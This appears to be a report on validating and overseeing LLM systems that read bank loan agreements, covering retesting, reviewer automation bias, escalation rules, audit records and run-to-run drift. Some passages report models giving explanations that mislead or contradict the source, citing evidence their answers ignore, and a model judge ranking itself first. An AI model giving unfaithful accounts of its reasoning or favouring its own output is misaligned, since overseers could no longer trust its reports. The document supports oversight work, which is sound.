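The main judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it graded its own output. Ahuja acknowledged this and added three more judges. All four ranked Llama last, which makes that result fairly reliable. They disagreed on the order of the other three models, and GPT-5.5 ranked itself first.

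A score of 4.95 is weak evidence that a model can read a loan agreement. Ahuja cut every document to 6,000 tokens, so the test excluded later text, such as a covenant on page 74. No humans graded the outputs. The published averages and the total of 104 scored outputs also imply that the judges scored only eight of the 18 debt documents.

Ahuja's pass mark is more useful than the ranking. To pass, an output must average at least 4.0 and score at least 3 for every quality, and any 0 or 1 disqualifies it. On company profiles, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged exactly 4.00 but scored 2.67 for usefulness, so it would fail. A system that reported the example loan's limit as $50 million might get 0 for numerical consistency and 5 for everything else. It would average 4.29 and fail only because of the 0.

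### Retesting after a change

A validation result applies to the system that the bank tested. Payzun and colleagues recommend treating a new model, prompt or search method as a controlled change, and repeating tests on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios. For a loan system, four changes are especially likely to matter:

| Change | Example of a new error | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
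| Model | It answers "not found" more often | The full set, including hostile cases |
| Prompt | A fix for amendments breaks the reading of sublimits | All fields that the prompt covers |
| File converter | It drops the last row of a schedule | Tables, scans and number formats |
| Contract type | German notation turns 10.000 into ten | A new test set for that type |

The quickest way to see what changed is to run the old and new versions on the same contracts and read only the answers that differ. Suppose they differ on 12 of 300, and the new version is right on nine of those and the old one on three. Overall accuracy has improved by two percentage points. But if one of the three new errors is a wrong commitment, the bank should find the cause before it switches. If answers vary between runs of the same version, the testers need to run each version several times, or they may mistake random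 variation for an effect of the new version.

Test sets also become less useful as developers work with them. Once developers have studied a contract that the system got wrong and fixed the problem, they can still use it to check that the fault stays fixed, but it no longer shows how the system handles unfamiliar documents. The bank therefore has to keep adding contracts that nobody on the project has seen.

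### Running beside the existing process

Before relying on a system, the bank can run it on live contracts while staff work as usual and nobody acts on its answers. Staff should finish their own check before they see the system's answer. Someone else then reviews each case where the two differ, because staff make mistakes too. This trial reveals problems that a prepared test set can miss, such as files that arrive late or a service that slows down at the end of a quarter.

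Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that checking only the items a system flags can never put an upper limit on how many problems it has missed. To set that limit, someone has to examine a random sample of the unflagged items, under rules fixed beforehand.

In the earlier example, ten of the bank's 1,000 contracts have a real problem. The system flags 52 contracts, including eight of the ten, and leaves 948 unflagged. If reviewers read 245 of the unflagged contracts at random and find no problems, they can say with 95% confidence that the system missed fewer than ten. It could still have missed nine, and since it found eight, its recall would be 47%. To rule out even one miss at the same confidence, reviewers would have to read 901 of the 948. Because real problems are so rare, a trial needs altered contracts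 mixed in with the live ones and clearly marked in the bank's own records so that nobody lends on them.

After a successful trial, the bank can start with one team or one type of loan, and keep sampling unflagged contracts for as long as it uses the system.

### Systems the bank cannot inspect

Many banks will buy a system whose model and prompts they never see. They can still run their own sealed test through the same interface that staff will use. They can also ask the vendor for:

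- results for each field on loan agreements, with the number of contracts and how many law firms drafted them
- the version of the model and file converter, recorded with every answer
- the right to stay on a tested version for a fixed period after an update
- an account of what happens when the model is unavailable, including any switch to a weaker one
- a written promise not to train on the bank's test contracts

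None of these requests requires the vendor to reveal how its model works.

Because a vendor may not announce every change, the bank can also run a small fixed set of contracts through the system each week. If an update makes the system wrong on 10% of contracts like these, a set of 30 has about a 96% chance of showing at least one error. At a 1% error rate, the chance is only 26%. The weekly check can therefore catch an update that causes many errors, but it can't replace a full retest.

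If a vendor won't say which version of its product produced an answer, the bank can't tell which test results still apply. The bank could reasonably use such a product only for searching and have a lawyer read each passage it finds in the agreement itself.

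## Human review of the model's answers

Even a system that passes validation will get some contracts wrong, and the bank relies on reviewers to catch these errors before anyone acts on them. Reviewers can check every answer, only the cases the system flags, or a random sample. They can also read each contract and write down their own answer before they see the system's.

### The same 1,000 contracts under each arrangement

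Suppose a bank checks 1,000 contracts, of which 20 have a wrong limit. The system flags 18 of the 20, along with 49 of the 980 sound contracts. Reviewers therefore receive 67 contracts, about 27% of which have a wrong limit. The other two contracts with wrong limits are among the 933 the system passed.

If the bank also checks 100 of those 933 at random, the chance that the sample will include neither error is (833/933) × (832/932), or about 80%.

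The table assumes that a reviewer takes 10 minutes to check an answer against the contract, or 30 minutes to find the limit without help and then compare it with the answer.

| Arrangement | Reviewer hours | Wrong limits that reach a reviewer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every answer | 167 | 20 | Attention may drift, because 98% of the contracts are sound |
| Flagged cases only | 11 | 18 | Nobody sees the errors the system missed |
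| Random sample of 100 | 17 | 2 on average | Most errors get through |
| Flagged cases plus 100 unflagged ones | 28 | About 18 | Usually misses the last two errors |
| Read every contract first | 500 | 20 | Cost, and the reviewers' own misreadings |

Reviewers will not catch every error that reaches them. If they catch 80%, they stop about 14 of the 20 wrong limits by checking only the flagged cases and 16 by checking every answer. Checking every answer keeps that small advantage only if reviewers are almost as careful over 1,000 mostly sound contracts as over 67 suspicious ones. If their detection rate on the full set drops below 72%, the bank does 15 times the work and catches fewer errors than it would by checking only the flagged cases.

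Random sampling is more useful for measuring errors than for stopping them. A bank that checks 100 similar unflagged contracts every month would expect to find two or three wrong limits in a year, which is enough to show that the system misses some errors.

Whether the extra hours are worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking every line of a financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking everything saves time if the error rate is above 4.5% (27/600). In the bank's case, checking all 933 unflagged contracts would take about 156 hours and find at most two wrong limits, which is at least 78 hours for each one found. That is far too long to spend finding a wrong notice address. It may be worthwhile for a limit that lets a borrower draw millions too much, although many wrong limits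 never lead to a payment. A bank could reasonably confirm every commitment on its large loans and, for minor fields, review only flagged cases and a sample.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead a reviewer to confirm the outdated $50 million limit even with the amendment open on the screen, or to overlook a missing covenant because the system did not flag it.

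No published experiment seems to have tested people checking AI answers about financial contracts. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found only a few academic evaluations of legal AI of any kind. The most similar experiments involve company figures, budgets and court files.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke one of the task's definitions, although those definitions were on every screen.

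In the example loan, the corresponding mistakes would be reading $60 million as $80 million, using the $50 million figure from the old agreement, and counting debt that the covenant's definition excludes. Each kind of error appeared in only a few tables, so the percentages partly reflect how hard those tables were. Still, the gap is a reason to have a reviewer who knows loan agreements check the definitions.

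A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI overlooked more errors than sceptics did. When participants had to supply the right figure after rejecting an answer, they rejected fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones, and overall accuracy barely changed. Many review screens also make rejecting more work, because approving takes one click and rejecting means filling in a form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking for a reason in both cases. For a credit limit, the reviewer could enter the number of the page that states the limit, whether or not the system got it right.

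Managers with experience of this kind of work miss many errors too. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The finance managers checked budgets. The researchers told some managers that the drafts came from an AI tool, and told others that they came from an "AI employee" or a human employee. At companies with no AI agents on their organization charts, managers in the AI tool group found about 42% of the errors, and about 71% of their flags were correct.

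Managers who believed a human had written the drafts did no better, so most of the missed errors probably came from the difficulty of reviewing quickly, with little effect from deference to AI. The "AI employee" label also made no difference on average. It lowered review scores by about 16% among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organizational charts, but this result comes from one subgroup in a preliminary paper.

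Automation bias may also be weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four used experts on familiar tasks, while many of the others paid online workers to make judgments they had no stake in.

Some professionals trust AI too little. Gies Business (2026) describes research in which auditors who felt that AI threatened their skills discounted good advice because it was based on AI output. A credit officer who did this might replace the system's correct $60 million with the $50 million they remember from the original agreement.

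### When people and AI do better together

The closest evidence on legal documents comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling for a creditor after the debtor fails to respond. California courts are supposed to check that the creditor's papers meet a list of requirements, and each file is about 55 pages long.

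The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 real cases, with up to 10 minutes for each. In a randomly chosen half of the reviews, the student also saw an AI recommendation for every requirement, with quotations linked to the file. These reviews were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and took 26% less time. The table shows the accuracy for each requirement.

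| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and lawsuit filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

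Students with AI did best on six of the seven requirements, but their lead over the AI alone was only one to three points and not statistically significant. Their lead over students working alone is much better established. It was largest on requirements that meant searching many pages for a fact, much like looking for a commitment in a loan agreement.

The last row is the closest to comparing a contract with its approved terms, and the accuracy figures don't show an important change. With AI, students caught about 17 of the 18 real mismatches, compared with 11 without it, but they also wrongly rejected about 18 sound cases, up from about 13. A lender would gladly accept five more false alarms to catch six more wrong amounts. However, AI did not improve detection of defects in debtors' addresses, where students using it found about 12 of 19, one fewer than those without it.

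Court staff have about four minutes per case, less than the students had. The researchers found major defects in six of 92 sampled requests for default judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements studied. A bank that gives its reviewers four minutes per loan agreement would probably get similar results.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians also rose, from 70.8% to 82.6%, when they could see a model's answer. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Reviewers like these help when the model is usually right, but they don't reliably catch its mistakes.

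### Reading the contract before the answer

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgments about whether the share was above 25%, but also to reverse 38 correct ones. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

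A reviewer who commits to an answer first, such as $50 million, may look for reasons to defend it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory checks can become a formality or make users more attached to a mistaken first view. The bank can reduce this second risk by sending every disagreement to someone who has not yet given an answer.

One option is to show the reviewer the evidence but hide the model's answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking a model's work. When the model was wrong, people who saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence were significantly less accurate than people who had no help. People who got help without a verdict were also somewhat less accurate than those with no help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

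For the example loan, the screen could show the amendment and the schedule of lenders beside an empty field. The reviewer enters a figure, and the software compares it with the system's $60 million. This takes much less time than reading the whole agreement, but the reviewer depends on the system to choose the pages. If it shows only the original agreement, both figures will be $50 million. The screen should therefore also show the document register, so the reviewer can see that an amendment exists.

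Reviewers can also misunderstand a correct answer. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the FRC, the British audit regulator, gives the example of an auditor mistaking a tool's summary of the lease-related parts of a contract for a summary of the whole contract. Similarly, a loan officer could read "within the commitment" as permission to pay out the $8 million, even though the system had not yet tested the debt covenant.

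### How LEXI divides the work

LEXI, the due-diligence system that Hübers and colleagues described in November 2026, first sorts each document into one of 72 types. If one type clearly fits, the system can apply it without asking a lawyer. Otherwise, a lawyer chooses from a ranked list. The type determines which questions the system then asks about the document.

Lawyers review the extracted answers more strictly. They can confirm, edit or reject each one, and only reviewed answers can go into the draft report. They also write the recommendations and set the risk ratings, which the model may not change. The same division makes sense for loan agreements, where the system can find the terms and a person can decide what they mean for the lender.

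Sorting is the weaker point because an error there can prevent a question from being asked. In a test on 149 documents from two real takeovers, GPT-5.4 was allowed to reason first, and its first choice of type was right for 98.1% of documents in one takeover and 95.2% in the other. In the second takeover, the right type was missing from the model's list for about three of the 73 documents. If one of those were a credit amendment filed as a corporate document, nobody reviewing the answers would see a question about its limit.

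The study did not measure how long the lawyers took, how often they changed an answer or how many errors they caught. It therefore shows that a law firm can organize the work this way, but not that the lawyers make fewer mistakes.

### Deciding which answers to escalate

Escalation means passing a case to someone with the knowledge and authority to decide it. Disagreement between two systems is a good reason to escalate, as the comparison of formula translators showed. A second system also finds errors that the first misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93.

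All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Two systems that never received the July amendment may also agree on $50 million, so agreement is a poor reason to skip a check. Litvak also did not count false alarms, and pooling several systems would normally produce more of them.

An answer without a quotation should always go to a person. But *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) points out that a model can quote a covenant threshold word for word and still give a recommendation that ignores it. In the example loan, the system could quote "including after each new drawing" and then test only the existing $57 million of debt. A reviewer should therefore check the calculation as well as the quotation.

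Large amounts justify escalation even when nothing suggests that the answer is wrong, because an error would be expensive. The amount used to decide whether to escalate should come from the payment request or the credit approval. If the system misreads $60,000,000 as $60,000, a rule based on the extracted figure would fail to escalate one of the bank's larger loans.

Some tools use another model to decide which answers need human review. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), this cut the estimated time for reviewing legal answers by about 30%. People then checked the answers the model had cleared and gave them an average correctness score of 0.96, so some errors would have skipped review.

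A model can state high confidence in a wrong answer, so the confidence it gives with each answer is an unreliable signal for reviewers. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested models on Indian contract law and reports rates of high-confidence errors as high as 31.7%. The models had particular trouble with rules amended in 2018. A model checking a financial contract could make the same kind of error by confidently stating a credit limit that has since been changed.

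A bank can test the confidence signal on several hundred answers that people have already checked. Suppose 20 are wrong, and the model gave 12 of those a confidence of at least 95%. A rule that escalates everything below 95% would then catch only the other eight errors. If correct answers fall below 95% almost as often as wrong ones, the bank would do better to choose cases for review at random.

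### Who approves and who can stop a payment

Separation of duties means no single person can make a change and approve it. The loan officer who arranged the deal, and may earn a bonus from it, should not confirm its limit. Staff who maintain the system's prompts should not approve its answers, and the person who enters a limit should not release money against it.

For large amounts, a bank can require a second approver. If two people each catch 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%. If each catches 31%, as with the definitions in the greenhouse gas test, together they catch 52%. The real figures are likely to be lower because both people see the same screen, and the second may trust the first. The second approver should therefore work from the signed documents without seeing the first person's decision.

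Reviewers are not very good at deciding when they need this help. In the study by Wiles and colleagues, about 98% of managers asked for a second reviewer when it was free. The researchers then offered a reward for asking if the manager had found less than half the errors, and a penalty for asking needlessly. The share fell to about 45%, and only 58% of managers made the choice that their own results justified. (These figures are for the AI tool group at companies without AI agents on their charts.)

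A fixed threshold is safer. If a bank requires a second approval for drawings above $5 million, an $8 million drawing needs one. Two $4 million drawings should need one too, so the rule has to apply to a borrower's total drawings over a period such as 30 days.

Someone also needs the power to stop a payment, as the OCC's framework suggests. In a loan-approval example, *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives the final decision to a loan officer or risk manager who can override the system and suspend its use.

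Any reviewer should be able to stop a payment for a few hours easily, without first proving that the system is wrong. Refusing the drawing altogether is more serious, because a wrongful refusal can breach the loan agreement. Escalated cases therefore need a deadline before the date the lender must pay, and a named person who will be available to decide.

### Measuring the reviewers

The most direct way to test human review is to add known errors to the normal workload and count how many the reviewers catch. The bank should mix easy errors, such as a wrong digit, with superseded limits and misapplied definitions. It should also include correct answers that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the planted cases and remove them before their figures reach the limit database.

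A test of human reviewers should include the errors that models typically make. *AI Output* (Hom, 2026) mentions accounting firms that published AI-invented sources after human reviewers failed to catch them. AB magazine argues that traditional reviews look for the mistakes people make, such as wrong calculations. For a loan team, a good test case would be an accurate quotation from an outdated agreement.

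A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 could have a true rate from about 44% to 97%. With 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Most banks will have to combine results across a team or over several months.

The override rate, or how often reviewers reject the system's conclusion, is easier to collect. In the 1,000-contract example, 49 of the 67 flags are false, so careful reviewers should dismiss about 73% of the flags. A reviewer who upholds every flag is probably not reading the contracts, and one who dismisses 95% has probably grown used to false alarms and is dismissing real problems too. But a reviewer can dismiss the right number of flags and still choose the wrong ones, so the bank also has to recheck a sample of decisions, including those where the reviewer agreed with the system.

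The time a reviewer spends on a case can reveal approvals that were too fast to be real checks, since nobody can compare an amendment with a schedule of lenders in eight seconds. Otherwise, it is a weak measure. In the greenhouse gas experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds both on answers they judged correctly and on those they misjudged, although people who spent more time overall tended to be more accurate.

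Asking reviewers how confident they are is even less useful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents on several tasks. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. Many ran tests and inspected the output without producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. For the example loan, that evidence is the July amendment, so the bank should check whether the reviewer opened it before approving the limit.

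## Keeping a record that others can check

A bank can find out whether a reviewer opened the July amendment only if the review system recorded it at the time. The question may come up years after the drawing, when the reviewer may have forgotten or left the bank.

Several people might need the record of a check. A reviewer correcting an answer needs the passage it was based on. An auditor testing a bank's controls picks a few dozen past checks and looks for evidence that someone with authority approved each one. An examiner may ask how an important output came about, and an investor buying the loan wants to know which documents set a particular limit. After a default, a court may have to establish what the lender knew and when.

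Suppose the file on the example loan holds only this memo: "The requested drawing of $8 million exceeds the availability remaining under the revolving facility. We recommend that the lender decline the request." The memo is fluent but wrong, because the borrower had $12 million available and the real obstacle was the debt covenant. None of these readers could discover the error from the memo, because it names no limit, document or date.

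Legal 500 objects that machine-written memos can be "accurate but uninflected, comprehensive but unweighted". A credit file is supposed to show that someone who understood the borrower made the decision. A complete technical log wouldn't show this, so the record also needs the reviewer's reasons.

### A record of the $8 million request

A usable record of the run that applied the old $50 million limit might look like this. A fingerprint is a short code that identifies the exact contents of a file.

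| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | $8 million drawing, 15 July 2026 |
| Files read | Original credit agreement, signed copy, fingerprint 7c1e…; March compliance certificate, fingerprint b20a… |
| Extracted text | Both files in full; converter version 3.2; fingerprints 91d4… and 05fe… |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version and supplier; prompt version 14, with all the text sent |
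| Settings sent | Output limit of 4,000 tokens; no temperature setting |
| Model output | Total revolving commitment: USD 50,000,000 |
| Source quotation | "The total Revolving Commitments are $50,000,000", section 2.1, page 31 |
| Rules and calculation | Rule set 6: 48 + 8 = 56, which is more than 50, so refuse. Debt covenant not tested |
| Warnings | None; the document register lists no amendments |
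| Reviewer's decision | J. Ortiz, 14:10: refuse, offer $2 million. Reason: "over the limit". Opened page 31 |
| Correction, 22 July | M. Chen: July amendment missing from files and register. Limit is $60 million. Covenant rules out $8 million but allows $3 million |

The list of files reveals the fault because it omits the amendment. The record also shows that, although refusing the $8 million was right, the mistake led the lender to offer $1 million less than the borrower could have drawn.

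Chen added the correction as a new entry and left the original unchanged. If Chen had replaced 50 with 60, it would look from the file as if the lender knew the right limit on 15 July and offered too little anyway.

The same $50 million could have come from a fault at any other stage, and the record would then look different:

| What the record contains | Where the fault is |
|---|---|
| The amendment is not among the files | Collecting documents |
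| The amendment is there, but its extracted text lacks the new figure | File conversion |
| The extracted text has the figure, but the text sent to the model does not | Search |
| The model received both figures and answered $50 million | Model or prompt |
| The model answered $60 million, but the calculation used 50 | Rules |
| The calculation used 60, but the memo gives $50 million | Writing and review |

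An auditor can tell these apart only if the system keeps the output of every stage. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) fingerprinted each stage of a system that checks medical device documents against regulators' guidance. Switching to a different model of graphics chip changed 34 of the system's 776 verdicts, and the fingerprints showed at which stage each difference began.

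The record should show the settings the software actually sent. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, found that the logs for some Claude models listed a temperature of zero, although the requests had not included a temperature. (Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output.) When the same software could not find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, and the log did not distinguish these defaults from decisions the model had made. A loan system that defaults to "refuse" would need to mark those refusals as defaults.

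Missing entries can be hard to notice. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, deleted some or all of the model's lookup steps from the records of 48 runs. The records of repeated runs of the same case still matched perfectly, because each had lost the same steps. Comparing them with a separate log from the program that ran the lookups exposed every deletion. A lender could similarly compare the files listed in its record with the storage system's log.

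### How a fingerprint reveals changes

A hash is a fingerprint that a program calculates from every byte of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a hash of 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing $60,000,000 to $80,000,000 gives a completely different one. If the lender stores the amendment's hash at signing, anyone can recalculate it in 2030 and compare it with the stored one to see whether the file has changed.

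The fingerprint can't show what changed, so the lender has to keep the file too. Harmless changes, such as saving a PDF again, also alter the fingerprint. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, store one fingerprint for each file and another for its extracted text, which helps to narrow down the cause. If only the file's fingerprint has changed, the wording is probably intact. If only the text's fingerprint has changed, the conversion software is the likely cause.

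Someone who can edit both the file and the record can also replace the fingerprint. One defence is a chain in which each entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint, so altering an old entry breaks the link to the next. Suzuki's system keeps its results in such a chain. A person with full access could still rebuild the whole chain, so the lender should regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone outside the team.

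None of this establishes that the original file was right. A contract with the altered $80 million limit has a perfectly valid fingerprint.

### Replaying a run and reconstructing a decision

An auditor reconstructs a decision by using stored material to work out what the system read, what it answered and what the reviewer did. This doesn't require a model. Replaying a decision means running the system again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the record.

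If the bank adds the amendment to the folder on 22 July and repeats the check in August, the system will correctly report $60 million, but that result is not evidence of what Ortiz saw on 15 July. To repeat the July check, the bank has to use the files that were in the folder on 15 July.

Replaying is more useful for confirming a cause. The auditor can run the July files again with the amendment added and everything else unchanged. If the answer changes to $60 million, the missing amendment was probably the whole problem. If it stays at $50 million, the system has a second fault. This test requires a system that gives the same answer when nothing has changed, and many systems don't.

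### How often repeated runs agree

*LLM Output Drift*, the November 2025 IBM study, measured how often models gave identical outputs when they repeated three financial tasks. Five models answered questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, wrote short client summaries with a required disclaimer, and turned requests into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at a temperature of zero and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs. The table shows the share of identical outputs at a temperature of zero.

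| Model | Questions about reports | Client summaries | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The researchers measured how much the wording changed by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one output into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer output. By this measure, "$60 million" is very close to "$50 million" (one edit in 11 characters) but much further from "USD 60,000,000", which is the same amount.

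They therefore measured changed facts separately. Two outputs counted as different if they cited different sources or if a number changed by more than 5%. At a temperature of 0.2, the facts in Qwen's answers changed in up to 37.5% of runs on the questions about reports. A 5% tolerance is too loose for a credit limit, since an answer that moved from $60 million to $58 million would count as unchanged.

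The researchers conclude that banks should use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work, but the evidence for that is thin. They tested only one model with 120 billion parameters, and its database queries agreed more often at the higher temperature (31%) than at zero, so randomness from the temperature setting doesn't seem to explain its inconsistency. Sixteen identical outputs are also compatible with a true agreement rate of about 81%.

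Newer work suggests that how a supplier runs a model greatly affects whether its outputs can be reproduced. Suzuki ran the open model Gemma 4 31B with a software setting that keeps each answer independent of other requests the computer is processing. All 350 outputs matched those from an earlier run. With the setting off, the output varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the verdict varied on 5. The run took 18% longer with the setting on.

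Customers of hosted models can't usually control this. Suzuki also sent the 70 prompts to seven commercial models, each through two suppliers' interfaces, five times a day for two days. All 14 combinations of model and interface gave varying outputs, and 12 changed at least one verdict. Through Anthropic's own interface, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 prompts within a day and the passages it cited on 23. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a verdict within a day but did so between days, so a bank that tested it in one afternoon would have missed the changes.

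Copying a credit limit is easier than deciding whether a document meets a requirement, so credit limits may vary less between runs. The bank should still compare quotations as well as answers, because one run might cite the July amendment and the next might cite the old agreement. A reviewer could then approve the first and have good reason to reject the second.

Models that choose their own steps vary more from run to run. In July 2026, Khatchadourian gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases three times each. Their decisions matched across runs 94% to 95% of the time, but their full sequences of lookups, including the search terms, matched only 45% to 52% of the time. In one case, Sonnet escalated all three times, although its search found no history in one run and a record of 50 similar cases in the other two.

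### When the model is no longer available

Suppliers withdraw hosted models on a few months' notice. Records for a five-year loan could be needed for 11 years, because New York law generally allows six years to sue. For most of that time, nobody will be able to repeat the original run, so the stored files and outputs will be the only evidence of it.

A bank that runs an open model itself can archive the model, the serving software and the drivers. It can then replay runs for longer, but not indefinitely, because the hardware also goes out of production. Suzuki's configuration would not run on one older graphics chip.

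The bank should therefore do its replays while the model is still available, ideally soon after an answer is disputed, and store the results. Once the model is no longer available, the bank can run the old files through a new model and list the answers that differ. This is a good way to find loans that need another look, but it can't prove what the old model would have answered.

### Repeating the same mistake

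A checker can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Khatchadourian compares two AI checkers that decide whether a banking assistant may take an action. Each judged 108 invented situations three times. One repeated its most common verdict 98.7% of the time but followed the written rules in only 54.5% of its answers. The other was less consistent, at 93.1%, but followed the rules in 82.6% of its answers. The more consistent checker gave the same wrong answer all three times in 46 situations, compared with 9 for the other.

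### A model's explanation of its own answer

If an auditor asks the model why it refused the drawing, the model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text. The explanation will usually sound sensible, but it isn't a log of the calculation that led to the refusal.

Such explanations do carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then tried to predict how each one would answer a slightly different question. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11% to 37% of their prediction errors. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models.

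In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and said it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men with the four women on the other path, it intervened. A credit officer who relied on the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that the model would let the car continue again.

A model's explanation sometimes contradicts the document. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between candidates described in short profiles and to say what was missing from a profile they rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. When a fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. Adding the fact had a clearly greater effect than adding an irrelevant sentence in only some of the tests.

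Larger models may be better at naming an edit that would change their own answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling in model size went with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that worked. Mayne's team found no such clear trend among commercial models. Asking for an explanation can also affect the decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes, so a validated prompt needs retesting if that request is added.

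The explanation belongs in the record as one of the system's outputs, but its value as evidence is limited. For the example drawing, the formula and the figures that went into it are much stronger evidence of how the code got its result, because the code must have used them.

### Changing the cited fact

When a model, rather than a formula, makes a recommendation, the bank can test whether the evidence the model cites affects the recommendation. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tested this on alerts about possible money laundering. Its system recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating each alert, and cites transactions and policies as evidence.

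The researchers removed an important piece of evidence that the system had cited and ran the system again. To pass, the system had to stop citing it and adjust its reasoning or recommendation as expected. They also changed individual facts, such as the risk rating of a customer's trading partner, to see whether a small change would reverse the recommendation.

| System | Citations that exist | Statements their citations support | Passed the removal test |
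|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no document search | 62% | 54% | 39% |
| Model with document search | 96% | 83% | 57% |
| Document search plus checks with changed facts | 98% | 88% | 76% |

Relying on quotation checks alone is risky. Almost all of the citations from the system in the middle row were real, but the system failed the removal test 43% of the time.

The improvement in the last row may be partly circular, since the system's own checks resemble the test. The alerts came from artificial data, and a rules program or small scoring model was used in place of expert judgment. The paper also doesn't name the language models, which makes the result hard for others to repeat.

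A lender can still use the method. Suppose a model recommends allowing a $3 million drawing on the example loan and cites the July amendment. The auditor makes test copies of the file and asks again:

| Change to the test copy | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Remove the amendment, and its entry in the register | Limit of $50 million; refuse, because drawings would reach $51 million |
| Change the new limit from $60 million to $50.5 million | Limit of $50.5 million; refuse |
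| Remove an unrelated clause about notices | No change |

As with any comparison of two runs, the auditor should repeat each version several times.

If the model still recommends the $3 million drawing after the amendment is removed, its recommendation didn't depend on the amendment it cited. The recommendation may still have been right in July, but the bank can no longer give the quotation as the reason for it.

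### Two designs for checkable records

Ahn and Kim built a system that writes investment briefings about 25 Korean companies. A fact can enter a briefing only as one of 113 stored claims, each linked to a source document and a company. Code selects the claims, a language model writes the answer, and code checks the result before anyone reads it.

The researchers first tested the records with a fixed template in place of the language model. Across 30 questions, all 109 expected references led to a stored claim, and every answer had a complete trail. They then damaged one part of a valid record at a time, for example by breaking a source link, and the checks caught all seven faults.

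Three language models wrote answers in 270 runs, and every run passed the checks on trails, links and leaked internal data. But 72 runs failed some other check, for instance because the answer left out a required claim. Putting the rules in the prompt was not enough without also checking them in code. In a separate test with one model, no answers broke a rule when the checks were on, but 30 of 120 did when nothing checked the output, all in response to questions designed to provoke violations.

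These tests did not cover whether the stored claims were true. If an employee stored "$50 million from 1 July 2026" with a working link to the old agreement, the claim would pass every check. A second person should therefore approve each claim about a credit limit before the system uses it.

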